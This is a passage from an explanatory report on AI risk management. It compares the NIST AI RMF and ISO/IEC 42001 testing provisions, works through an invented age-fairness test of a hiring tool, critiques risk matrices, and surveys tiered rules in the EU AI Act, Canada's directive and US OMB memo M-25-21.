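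The testing standards come closer to doing that. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 is a series for software of any kind, with parts on concepts, processes, documentation and test design techniques. Risk is its main basis for choosing tests. The tester identifies what could go wrong, estimates each problem's likelihood and severity, combines them into a level of exposure, and then chooses a response to the most serious risks first.

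*Overview of testing AI systems* (ISO, 2025) applies this series to AI. Testers must choose how to treat risks based on the risks' exposure and category. This links testing to risk more firmly than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. A treatment can be a kind of test, a stage at which to test, a review of documents or data, or a general practice. For example, an organisation might test continuously if a system's behaviour can change while it is in use. Sometimes the best treatment is a measure other than testing, such as a lower refund cap.

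ISO adds two stages to ordinary software testing, and each finds problems that the other could miss. Data quality testing checks the data behind a model, and model testing checks whether the model performs acceptably in its intended use. For the screening tool, the company could first check whether the training data include enough older applicants, and then whether the model rejects older applicants too often.

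The specification calls these stages "test levels", which are different from risk tiers and assurance levels. It defines risk as the probability and severity of a negative event, whereas ISO/IEC 42001's definition also includes good effects. A company that uses both should keep possible benefits out of the score that determines its tests, or a very profitable system might get a lighter test than its dangers justify.

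ISO says that repeating a model's initial tests periodically once it is in use is essential, but gives no general interval. According to the AIQI Consortium's undated FAQ, no widely adopted standard fully covers how to keep performance consistent when developers retrain a model or change the underlying technology. If a supplier replaces the language model behind all three of the company's tools, the company will have to decide for itself which tests to rerun.

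The rest of the 42119 series is being published slowly. In January 2026, *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (SGS, 2026), an overview from a testing and certification firm, described the series as just beginning. Part 3 covers methods that complement testing: mathematical proof, simulation and evaluation techniques such as benchmarking. ISO declined to specify a single approach for all AI systems in the first final draft (ISO, 2025), which it sent back to the committee in October 2025. A second draft (ISO, 2026) reached the approval stage on 6 February 2026 and was still a draft in August.

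## Mapping the two frameworks onto each other

An organisation that uses both frameworks can avoid duplicating work if it knows where they overlap. The usual tool for this is a crosswalk, a table that pairs the provisions of one framework with those of another. NIST publishes one for ISO/IEC 42001. It helps readers find corresponding provisions, but a pairing is weak evidence that meeting one provision also meets the other. Some of the loosest pairings concern security and fairness testing.

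### How to read the crosswalk

The crosswalk on NIST's website matches each of the 72 outcomes in the AI Risk Management Framework to at least one part of ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page, which links to the crosswalk, credits it to Microsoft. According to that page, a listing does not imply that NIST endorses the other document, or that either document fully covers the other. NIST staff check that a submission reflects the NIST framework accurately, but the listed conditions include no such check for the other document.

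Microsoft based the crosswalk on the final draft of the standard. An agenda from INCITS (2023), a US committee on information technology standards, shows that the committee planned a workshop with NIST on using the crosswalk for 28 September 2023, before the standard was published. The item numbers still lead to the same subjects in the published text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints, but a few labels are wrong. For example, the crosswalk lists "B.3.2 Management review inputs" beside Govern 3.2. B.3.2 covers roles and responsibilities, and the management review inputs are in clause 9.3.2, so it is unclear which one Microsoft meant.

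The crosswalk cites the guidance in Annex B of the standard rather than the controls in Annex A. The numbers correspond, so a company can replace the B with an A when it fills in its Statement of Applicability. It should also check which annex contains the sentence it relies on. If the match with NIST depends on the guidance, another company could apply the same control without doing what NIST recommends.

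A pairing in the crosswalk means only that two provisions are related. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out NIST's more exact method for cybersecurity and privacy documents. According to a summary by Cyber Compliance Watch, the method includes relationships such as "supports", "equivalent" and "contrary", and the mapper states which document maps to which. The AI crosswalk has no such labels, so its users have to read both provisions to work out how they are related.

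The table does this for the eight NIST provisions that bear most directly on how much to test.

| NIST provision | Partners in the crosswalk | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.3: level of risk management | 6.1.1, 6.1.2, 6.1.3 | Partly. The standard requires risk levels and treatment, but no rule that ties the amount of work to the level |
| Govern 1.6: inventory of AI systems | B.4.2 to B.4.6 | Poorly. These items cover the data, tools, computing and staff behind a system, and a company could document them without listing all its systems |
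| Map 1.5: risk tolerances | 6.1.1 | Well. Risk criteria separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones |
| Map 5.1: likelihood and magnitude | 6.1.2, B.5.2 | Well, although the standard requires likelihood only "where applicable" |
| Measure 1.1: most significant risks first | 6.1.1, 6.1.2 | Partly. The standard ranks risks for treatment, and does not require a list of risks left unmeasured |
| Measure 1.3: independent assessors | 6.1.2, 9.2.2, B.5.2, B.5.4, B.5.5 | Partly. Clause 9.2.2 requires impartial auditors of the management system, not independent testers of the AI |
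| Measure 2.6: safety within tolerance | 8.2, B.6.2.4, B.6.2.6, B.6.2.8 | Partly. None of the four requires evidence that the system can fail safely |
| Manage 1.2: order of treatment | 6.1.2, 6.1.3, 6.1.4, 9.3.3 | Well, although the standard does not mention available resources here |

The two frameworks match most closely on how a company sets its limits and ranks its risks, and less closely on who does the testing and what the tests have to show.

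### One control and twelve outcomes

The crosswalk pairs B.6.2.4, the item on verification and validation, with 12 NIST outcomes: one under Govern, one under Map, seven under Measure and three under Manage. Someone mapping from ISO/IEC 42001 to NIST might therefore mark all 12 outcomes as met based on a single control.

Applying an ISO/IEC 42001 control usually doesn't satisfy every NIST subcategory mapped to it. For example, a company could apply the control to its meeting summariser with a one-line rule that a developer compares 20 summaries with recordings before release. This rule would contribute to Measure 2.5, which calls for evidence that a system is valid and reliable. It would not contribute to Measure 2.13, which calls for the company to evaluate whether its tests and metrics are effective, or to Manage 4.2, which calls for it to build improvements into updates and regularly consult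 the people affected.

The crosswalk omits Clause 8.1, which requires an organisation to run the tests it has defined. A reader who follows the crosswalk from a NIST outcome to B.6.2.4 therefore finds a duty to plan tests but no reference to the duty to run them.

Manage 1.1 is the decision on whether to go ahead with a system. The crosswalk's list for it also omits B.6.2.5, which covers the requirements a system must meet before deployment. The list includes B.6.2.4 twice, so Microsoft may have mistyped B.6.2.5.

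### Three outcomes whose partners require no test

For security, fairness and performance in realistic conditions, the crosswalk leaves out B.6.2.4 and points to other parts of the standard. None of those parts requires the test that NIST describes.

Measure 2.3 calls for organisations to demonstrate performance in conditions similar to actual use. In the Playbook, NIST suggests doing this before deployment and documenting how the test setting differs from the real one. The crosswalk pairs this measure with B.7.4, on data quality, and B.6.2.6, on operation and monitoring. A company can satisfy the data control by checking its data without running the system, and the monitoring control mainly concerns systems already in use. The guidance in B.6.2.6 recommends but does not require that performance assessments resemble real use as closely as possible. B.6.2.4 would have been a better match because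 its guidance covers how well test data represent the intended use.

Measure 2.7, on security, maps to seven ISO/IEC 42001 controls, which cover data management, roles, links with other policies, the impact assessment process, objectives for development, design documents and objectives for use. The guidance for all seven mentions security, for example as an area that may need someone in charge or as a source of threats to consider during design. But none of the controls requires anyone to attack the system, so the company could complete all seven for its refund agent without anyone having tried to trick the agent into paying out. NIST's suggestions for the same outcome include red-team exercises and measuring how long the testers take to get past the defences.

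Measure 2.11, on fairness, corresponds to the two ISO/IEC 42001 controls on assessing impacts on people and on society. These controls require a company to assess and document potential impacts, and the guidance names fairness as one area to consider. The company could do this just by discussing who might lose out. NIST suggests a more demanding assessment, in which the company identifies the groups at risk, measures the harm to each, compares the results, and decides in advance how large a difference is acceptable and what to do if the system exceeds it.

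ISO/IEC 42001 connects fairness to testing through control A.6.1.2, but the crosswalk doesn't show this connection beside Measure 2.11. The control requires an organisation to set objectives for responsible development and build in measures to achieve them. The guidance uses fairness as its example. An organisation that chooses fairness as an objective should build it into data collection, training, verification and validation, and can require a specific test for unwanted bias.

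### From a fairness concern to a test record

Suppose the company worries that its screening tool rejects good applicants over 50. The figures that follow are invented. The company first records the concern in its impact assessment, including who could be harmed and how. The standard's guidance mentions the needs of elderly people and workers. The record should also name the people who carried out and approved the assessment. INCITS's *ISO/IEC 42005 to NIST AI RMF Crosswalk* (2025), which maps a draft of the impact assessment standard, pairs NIST's category on accountability with the draft's provisions on responsibilities and approval.

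The company then adopts fairness between age groups as an objective and keeps its release criterion of rejecting at most 5% of suitable applicants in any age group. It could instead have compared selection rates, meaning the share of each group that gets through. NIST's *Managing Bias in AI* (2022) quotes a US hiring guideline that does this, with a threshold of four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. The guideline covers race, sex and ethnic group, so applying it to age would be the company's own choice.

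For the test, someone outside the project takes 2,000 recent applications, 400 of them from people over 50. Recruiters judge which applicants are suitable without seeing names, ages or dates, because if their judgements were biased, the test could miss the same bias in the tool. They find 200 of the applicants over 50 suitable, and 800 of the others.

The tool wrongly rejects 24 of the 800 suitable younger applicants (3%) and 14 of the 200 suitable older ones (7%). Its overall error rate of 3.8% is under the limit, but its rate for the older group is over it. The tool would still have passed the four-fifths comparison, because it accepts 840 of all 1,600 younger applicants (52.5%) and 200 of all 400 older ones (50%), a ratio of about 0.95. The older group's selection rate is this high partly because the tool also accepts some unsuitable older applicants. A test record should therefore give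 the reason for choosing the measure. It should also give the counts, because with only 200 people in the older group, some of the difference could be due to chance.

The company stops the release and looks for the cause. NIST suggests checking for inputs that act as proxies for membership of a group, and the developers find that the tool gives weight to the year of graduation. They remove that input, and the tester repeats the test on new applications in case the developers have tuned the tool to the old ones. The tool now rejects eight of 200 suitable older applicants (4%) and, as before, 3% of the younger ones. The responsible manager approves the release.

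The record below would serve both frameworks.

| Entry | What the company writes down | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Suitable applicants over 50 may lose a chance at a job | Map 5.1 | 6.1.4, A.5.4 |
| Objective and limit | Fairness by age, with at most 5% of suitable applicants rejected in any group, and the reason for this measure | Map 1.5, Measure 2.11 | 6.1.1, A.6.1.2 |
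| Test plan | Source of the applications, the recruiters' method, and known differences from real use | Measure 2.1 and 2.3 | A.6.2.4 |
| Tester | Name, role and relationship to the project | Measure 1.3 | No direct requirement |
| First result | Date, version of the tool, 24 of 800 and 14 of 200 | Measure 2.11 | 8.1 |
| Decision | Release stopped, by whom and why | Manage 1.1 | A.6.2.5 |
| Change and second result | Graduation year removed, new applications, 8 of 200 | Measure 2.11 | 8.3 |
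| Approval | The manager who accepted the remaining risk | Manage 1.1 | 6.1.3, A.6.2.5 |

A company that started from the crosswalk's entry for Measure 2.11 would have found only A.5.4 and A.5.5, and could have stopped after recording the concern. For a ready-made format, it could look to the ISO specification on AI testing, which covers how to document tests using the templates for ordinary software, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue page, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*.

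### One evidence file or two

Companies that sell compliance products and services have an interest in showing that one set of records can satisfy several frameworks. The crosswalk from Data443, a security vendor, pairs the requirements with capabilities of its own product. Data443 describes NIST's Govern function and clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 as "the same governance terrain in different vocabularies". That description fits some of the provisions on policies and risk limits, but not those on testing. BSI's *AI governance and assurance webinar* (2026) sets the standard's controls beside articles of the EU AI Act, for example on monitoring a system after its release.

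In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Vinod Dhiman argues that such crosswalks obscure three differences between NIST's framework, the standard and the EU law. The first is legal status. Only the law is binding, and Dhiman calls it a category error to treat a certificate as proof of legal compliance. The second is scope. The law applies to AI systems and the companies that supply or use them, the framework covers managing risk over a system's life, and the standard covers an organisation's management system. The third is the concept of risk. Under the law, a system's risk class depends largely on whether its purpose is on a list, whereas users of the other two assess risk in context. A system can therefore be high-risk under the law even if its measured risk is modest, and Dhiman recommends recording both results instead of averaging them.

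The argument about legal status and risk is strongest for the EU law. The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are both voluntary, and both leave the organisation to assess risk in context. Still, a certified company that skips an ISO/IEC 42001 requirement can expect an auditor to object, while a company that skips a NIST outcome may not have to justify it to anyone. The difference in what the two documents govern matters more for testing. It helps explain why Measure 2.11, which concerns the fairness of a particular system, has counterparts in ISO/IEC 42001 that a company can satisfy by having a process for assessing impacts.

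Dhiman proposes that companies keep a single register, rather than separate files, that links each control to the provisions it serves and to the evidence for it. This should reduce duplicated work and the risk of assuming that a control for one framework satisfies another. Dhiman has not tested the scheme in the field and leaves measuring the savings to future work.

A shared file still makes practical sense. The finding that the screening tool rejected 14 of 200 suitable older applicants is the same under both frameworks, and a company of 40 people gains nothing by running the test twice or keeping two copies of the results that may come to differ. Sharing the conclusions as well is risky. If someone marks "fairness" as complete for both frameworks once the impact assessment is finished, neither list will show that the test is missing. The company can prevent this by keeping one file of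 evidence but a separate list of provisions for each framework, and having someone check each entry against that framework's wording. On the choice of tester, for example, NIST calls for an assessor who was not a front-line developer, while ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the choice to the company.

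## Assigning each AI system to a risk tier

Neither framework supplies risk tiers, so an organisation needs its own method of assigning them. Three common methods are a list of uses, a points questionnaire and a matrix of likelihood against severity. All three depend on rough estimates or loosely worded categories, and people who apply the same rules to the same system often disagree about its tier.

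### From inventory to approval

The company should classify each use of AI separately, even when several uses share a model, so its inventory needs separate entries for the summariser, the refund agent and the screening tool. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's 2026 study of 628 German AI startups, collected eight facts about each use that the company could record: its purpose, sector, autonomy, data, users and effect on individuals, whether it adapts after release, and whether safety depends on it. The company could also record which other systems the AI can operate.

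It then lists the people the system could harm, including those who never use it, such as job applicants. For each group, it estimates how bad the harm could be and how often it might happen in a year. It also asks whether anyone could undo the harm, which is easier after an overpaid refund than after a wrongly rejected job application.

Autonomy and access to tools affect both estimates. A clerk can stop a bad payment if the refund agent only drafts payments for approval, but if the agent pays customers itself, it can repeat the same mistake all weekend before anyone stops it.

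Finally, someone proposes a tier and a named manager approves it. The project's leader should not be the approver, because a high tier means more work for the project. The record of the decision should give the date, the reasons and the changes that would require a new rating, such as giving the system access to a new tool.

### A list, a questionnaire or a matrix

With a list, the company looks up the system's intended use. The EU's AI Act works this way, and its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* reduces the process to six questions, starting with whether the software counts as AI. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), lawmakers drew up the classes by assessing risks in the abstract, and companies must still assess their own systems.

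A list is quick to use, and a project leader can't easily argue that a listed use belongs in a lower tier. But it only covers dangers its writers thought to include. The EU list has no entry for shop refunds, so connecting the refund agent to the payment system would not make the agent high-risk under that list.

A points questionnaire can take such details into account. Suppose the company gives one point for each worrying answer. The refund agent and the screening tool each get two points, for affecting outsiders and using personal data. The agent gets three more for handling money, operating another system and acting without approval, for a total of five. The tool gets two more, for harm that is hard to reverse and mistakes that nobody notices, for a total of four. If the company doubles the points for the tool's last two answers, the tool scores six and overtakes the agent. The project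 management blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009) warns that such scores and weights can be highly subjective.

Some questionnaires let a single answer determine the tier instead of using points. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) built one for the EU law. Their users liked having a box to justify their answers, although the text did not affect the result. An approver could use such notes to see where the person filling in the form was unsure.

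To use a matrix, the company has to state its estimates of likelihood and severity. This takes more work than using a list, and the numbers can look more precise than they are. The company could also combine the methods, treating every use on a short list as high-risk and scoring the rest with a matrix.

### Scoring the three systems

In the matrix below, the rows show how often a harm happens and the columns show how severe it is each time. The score is the row number multiplied by the column number. The company treats scores up to 4 as low, 5 to 10 as medium, and 12 or more as high. All the figures in this example are invented.

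| How often | 1: up to $100 | 2: up to $1,000 | 3: up to $10,000 | 4: up to $100,000 | 5: over $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: over 100 times a year | 5 medium | 10 medium | 15 high | 20 high | 25 high |
| 4: up to 100 times a year | 4 low | 8 medium | 12 high | 16 high | 20 high |
| 3: up to 10 times a year | 3 low | 6 medium | 9 medium | 12 high | 15 high |
| 2: up to once a year | 2 low | 4 low | 6 medium | 8 medium | 10 medium |
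| 1: up to once in 10 years | 1 low | 2 low | 3 low | 4 low | 5 medium |

The company also has to assign a column to harms that can't be measured in money. It puts a lost job opportunity in column 4. Each system gets the tier of its highest-scoring risk.

| Risk | How often | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summariser misreports a decision | 50 times a year (4) | A few minutes to correct it (1) | 4, low |
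| The refund agent overpays | 900 times a year (5) | $20 (1) | 5, medium |
| A fraudster tricks the refund agent | 0.9 times a year (2) | $20,000 (4) | 8, medium |
| The screening tool rejects a suitable applicant | 32 times a year (4) | A lost chance at a job (4) | 16, high |

The screening tool's tier is fairly secure. Even if the company moved a lost chance at a job to column 3, the tool would score 12 and stay in the high tier.

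The refund agent's tier is much less certain. The company expects 90,000 conversations a year and one successful fraud in every 100,000, or 0.9 frauds a year. If the true rate is one in 80,000, it should expect about 1.1 a year, which moves the fraud up a row, raises its score from 8 to 12 and makes the agent high-risk. The agent also becomes high-risk if the rate stays at one in 100,000 but business grows to 110,000 conversations a year.

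Nobody can estimate that precisely, before release, how often such a rare event will happen. A cautious rule is to choose the higher tier whenever a plausible error in one estimate would put the system in that tier. Under that rule the refund agent is high-risk from the start, and the company accepts that some of the extra testing may prove unnecessary.

### The case against risk matrices

Risk matrices are popular in fields from terrorism risk analysis to road building. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions, and showed mathematically that they can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

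The company's matrix has this fault. A loss of $100 that happens 100 times a year costs $10,000 a year and scores 4, which is low. A loss of $110 that happens 11 times in ten years costs about $121 a year and scores 6, which is medium. The company would test harder for the second risk, which costs it about 80 times less. Official matrices can have the same fault. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells an example from Cox in which a matrix from a US military standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards illogically.

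Reversals are a particular danger when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as with the refund agent. Eight to Late (2009) explains Cox's finding that a matrix can then be "worse than useless", because ranking the risks at random would do better. For example, suppose a two-by-two matrix scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, with a cut at 0.5, and the two add up to 0.75 for every risk. A risk with values of 0.4 and 0.35 is low on both scales, so the matrix rates it low, and the product of the two is 0.14. A risk with values of 0.1 and 0.65 is high on one scale, so the matrix rates it medium, but its product is only 0.065. In this example, every risk rated low has a larger product than every risk rated medium.

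Cox suggested a minimum requirement called weak consistency, under which every risk in the top category must be larger than every risk in the bottom one. The company's matrix narrowly meets this requirement for financial losses, because every high risk costs more than $10,000 a year on average and no low risk does. Its reversals therefore all involve the medium tier, making that tier the least reliable.

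Coarse categories are another weakness. A mistake that happens 101 times a year falls in the same top row as one that happens a million times. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* advises against ranking by category, partly because it can hide that one risk is many times larger than the rest.

The numbering is arbitrary too. A review of 30 oil-industry papers that recommended risk matrices, summarised by SPE, an association of petroleum engineers, found that some users give the worst level the highest number and others the lowest. This choice can reverse a ranking. In the company's matrix, fraud (8) outranks overpayment (5), though each costs the company $18,000 a year. If 1 were the worst level instead of 5, overpayment would still score 5 (1 × 5) and fraud 8 (4 × 2), but lower scores would be worse, so overpayment would outrank fraud.

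### The case for using them anyway

Julian Talbot, a risk management writer who defends risk matrices, agrees with Cox's conclusion that people should use them with caution and explain the judgements built into them. But he objects that Cox's examples were badly designed and that hardly anyone uses a two-by-two matrix in practice. He also thinks poor resolution matters less if people combine related risks, because this usually reduces a list of several hundred to between 30 and 50.

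The objection about size is only partly convincing because the company's five-by-five matrix also produces reversals. Better design does help. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, considers reversals one of the most serious flaws of risk matrices but says users can avoid them by understanding the risk model behind the matrix and carefully mapping the levels to it.

Each step on either scale of the company's matrix is a tenfold increase, so the company should add the two numbers instead of multiplying them, just as one adds logarithms to multiply the original quantities. Overpayment and fraud then both score 6, as they should. The $10,000 and $121 risks both score 5, which is still too coarse but no longer ranks the smaller risk higher. Smaller reversals remain possible because each level covers a wide range.

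However, arithmetic can't correct a bad estimate, so a matrix can still be useful for discussing estimates. If one colleague puts the fraud in row 2 and another in row 3, they have to explain how many frauds they expect and why. Their reasons may be more useful to a tester than the score.

### Whether people choose the same tier

Most of the evidence on classification concerns the EU AI Act, whose classes many organisations need to apply. *AI Act* (2023), a study by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI, classified 106 systems used in ordinary business functions under drafts of the law. It rated 19 as high-risk (18%), 44 as low-risk (42%) and one as possibly prohibited. The classification of the other 42 (40%) was unclear. Nine of the ten systems in human resources were high-risk and 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were low-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance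 were unclear.

The causes included vague terms, such as "safety component", and too little detail about the systems. The study measured how clear the draft rules were to one group of experts. It did not measure whether separate raters agreed. The final law also differs from the drafts. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, which publishes the classifications, notes that they do not account for a later filter that can remove a listed use from the high-risk class.

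In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) measured how well people agreed when classifying cases under the draft EU AI Act. They recruited 16 people working in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background. Of the eight cases, four were obvious because the draft law covered them, and four were harder. Each participant classified four cases from the legal text and the other four with a decision tree of up to 12 questions. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and anything below 0.67 is too low even for tentative conclusions.

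| | Legal text only | With the decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Agreement on harder cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Correct answers on obvious cases | 65.6% | 71.9% |

The tree helped people a little with the obvious cases and seems to have made their answers on the harder ones worse. But the study was small. Each percentage represents 32 answers, so the improvement from 65.6% to 71.9% is only two more correct answers (23 instead of 21). People using the tree disagreed about one of the obvious cases, a system that recognises patients' emotions. Nearly half rated it limited-risk because it was meant to help patients, while the others rated it high-risk. On automatic transcription, the case most like the company's summariser, they agreed that the risk was not high but disagreed about whether transparency rules applied.

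Schnitzer and colleagues studied the final law with 78 employees of a company that has more than 100,000. They watched 11 use their questionnaire and had the other 67 use it alone. Of the 67, 21 reported trouble with particular questions, and nine named the question about whether other EU product laws required an outside assessment. In the observed sessions, people struggled most with systems that had many functions or were unfinished. Some also answered questions about prohibited uses based on how the system could be misused instead of what it was for. Schnitzer and colleagues did not check the answers for accuracy, so their results show where people had difficulty but not how often people chose the wrong class.

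Language models can also rate risk. In the startup study, five models voted on each product's class and two people reviewed the result. The vote matched the final label for 501 of 559 startups (89.6%). It rated 49 of the 270 low-risk startups as high-risk, but never put a high-risk startup in a lower class. The 89.6% probably overstates the models' accuracy, because the reviewers saw the models' answer before giving their own. It also leaves out 69 startups that the appliedAI Institute for Europe could not classify, mostly for lack of detail. On the other hand, newer models might do better, since those tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well out of date.

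Models can also underrate risk. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models gave 18 cybersecurity questions an average risk rating of 1.94, while human experts gave them 3.60. If the experts were right, a company that used those models would have tested too little. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) reports that limited and minimal risk are easy to confuse, depending on the keywords in the system's description, although the F1 score for recognising high-risk systems was 0.85.

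Similar training may help people agree. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters with the same professional profile sorted 87 requirements of the EU law into categories. Their agreement on duties about documents reached 0.73 on Fleiss' kappa, another scale on which 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest on whether a requirement concerned a risk specific to AI. According to the study, such agreement shows that the raters were consistent, not that their interpretation was right.

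None of these studies had several people independently classify the same systems under the final law, so the law's classes may be easier or harder to apply than Hanif and colleagues found. If the company has two people rate each system separately, one should come from outside the project, because two teammates may make the same mistakes.

### How classification goes wrong in practice

A team can lower a system's risk tier by splitting the system into parts. Suppose the company lists its screening tool as three systems: one extracts skills from applications, one scores them and one sorts the results. The extractor and the sorter look harmless on their own, although a mistake in either can prevent someone from getting a job. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU's draft guidelines require a provider to assess components that jointly influence a decision as one system. The company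 can apply the same rule to its own tiers by grouping everything that contributes to one decision.

Another mistake is to score a system only after counting its safeguards. The screening tool wrongly rejects 32 suitable applicants a year. If the company assumes that recruiters will catch all but one of these mistakes, the likelihood drops from 4 to 2 and the score from 16 to 8. The tool is then rated medium-risk and gets lighter testing, even though nobody has tested whether recruiters catch the mistakes. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft EU guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. The company should use the score before safeguards to decide how thoroughly to test the tool, and the score after safeguards to decide whether to release it. It should count a safeguard in the second score only if tests show that it works.

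A company can also fail to update a system's tier when its use changes. If managers began to rely on the summariser in performance reviews, and it misreported two decisions a year that each cost someone a $5,000 bonus, its score would rise from 4 to 9 and its tier from low to medium. Other changes may be harder to notice. The appliedAI Institute gives the example of shift-planning software, which may be low-risk while it relies on expected customer numbers but could become high-risk if it starts to use employees' characteristics. Each system's owner should therefore regularly confirm its purpose, data and tools.

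General-purpose assistants are hard to assign to a tier because they have no single use to rate. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission took comments on the draft until July.

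A company that gives its staff a general assistant can approve a list of uses, rate the risk of each and block the rest where possible. If it can't block them, it should give the assistant the tier of the riskiest use that staff are likely to try. Checking a sample of real requests, with proper regard for staff privacy, would show whether, for example, recruiters are already pasting in job applications.

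## Rules that tie fixed checks to a risk tier

A risk tier affects testing only if a rule links it to particular checks. NIST and ISO leave the organisation to write this rule, but several governments and older engineering standards provide one. Most of these schemes specify what kinds of evidence a riskier system needs and how independent the checker must be, but few specify how many tests to run or what error rate is acceptable.

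### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, places detailed duties on high-risk systems, requires transparency about some others, such as chatbots, and places few requirements on the rest. The provider determines which class its system belongs to. A provider is whoever develops a system and sells it or uses it under its own name, so a company that builds a hiring tool only for itself is also a provider.

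A provider can argue that a system on the high-risk list is exempt because it does only a minor task, such as sorting documents by type. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. If the company of 40 used its screening tool to hire in the EU, the tool would almost certainly be high-risk, because it uses personal data to judge individual applicants.

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions and keep test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. These duties are firmer than those in ISO/IEC 42001, which mentions acceptable error rates only in its guidance. But the Act requires only that the thresholds suit the system's purpose. The company could set its limit at rejecting 5% of suitable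 applicants, or 8%, and would have to defend its choice if an authority asked.

Who assesses the system before release depends on the kind of high-risk system.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before release |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | The provider |
| Listed biometric uses, if the provider has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses |
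| Other listed biometric uses | An outside body |
| AI that serves as a safety component of an already regulated product, such as some medical devices | Usually the outside body that assesses the product |

A provider that assesses its own system checks its quality management, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, have more power than a typical auditor. They can examine the training and test data, and they must run adequate tests themselves if the provider's tests do not satisfy them.

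The screening tool would therefore be in the Act's highest permitted class, but no outsider would have to test it. Buyers can tell whether a notified body took part in the assessment by checking whether the CE mark includes the body's identification number. National authorities can still demand the documentation after release, order a provider to withdraw a system, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These powers give providers a reason to take their own assessment seriously, although an authority may not investigate until someone complains.

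The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One obstacle has been a shortage of notified bodies, the Act's assessors. The AIQI Consortium wrote in an undated FAQ that it knew of none, because most member states had not yet set up the authorities that appoint them.

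### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has a finer scale. The Treasury Board introduced it in 2019 for federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which converts the answers into a percentage and an impact level. The department must publish the result.

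| Level | Score | Expected impact | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | The system may decide | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert | The system may decide | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person must decide | The head of the department |
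| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | At least two experts | A person must decide | The Treasury Board |

The experts can come from government, universities, non-governmental organisations or a specialist firm that the department hires. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary of it. Alternatively, it can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

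The directive requires testing for unintended bias at every level, including Level I. Higher levels mostly bring more outside scrutiny and human control. The directive does not set a number of test cases or require the expert to run the system, so some reviews may be much more thorough than others. Publication at least lets outsiders see what the expert did.

A department can also lower its system's level by describing its safeguards. The questionnaire gives separate scores for impact and mitigation. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, the department can deduct 15% from the impact score. A system with an impact score of 55% would drop below 50%, moving it from Level III to Level II. A person would then no longer have to make the final decision. This deduction is generous, since the safeguards may not have been tested yet.

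### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

The US government uses a single threshold for its own agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memo lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact. Each agency classifies its own uses and can rebut the presumption in writing.

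High-impact uses have to meet seven minimum practices:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment
- continued monitoring
- training for the people who operate the system
- human oversight
- a way for people to appeal
- consultation with users and the public

The tests must reflect the results the agency expects in real use. An agency without access to a supplier's model or source code must still test the system. It can query the system and examine the answers, or give the supplier test data and ask for the results. Querying is more trustworthy because the agency can see for itself what the system did. The company could also use this method if it bought its screening tool from a supplier that would not share the model.

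The impact assessment must include a review by someone in the agency who did not work directly on the system, and an official must accept the remaining risk. OMB does not require an outside tester. It gave agencies a year to comply and told them to stop using high-impact AI that did not meet the requirements.

However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risk to rights or safety, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer has to record the reasons, report the waiver to OMB and review it every year. Waivers make the scheme less strict, but they leave a record of who decided to skip a check and why. A company that writes its own testing rules will also need exceptions, and could copy this procedure.

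A single threshold is easier to apply than four levels, but it treats all systems above it the same. An agency could satisfy the seven practices with modest tests whether a system delays a few payments or helps control a dam.

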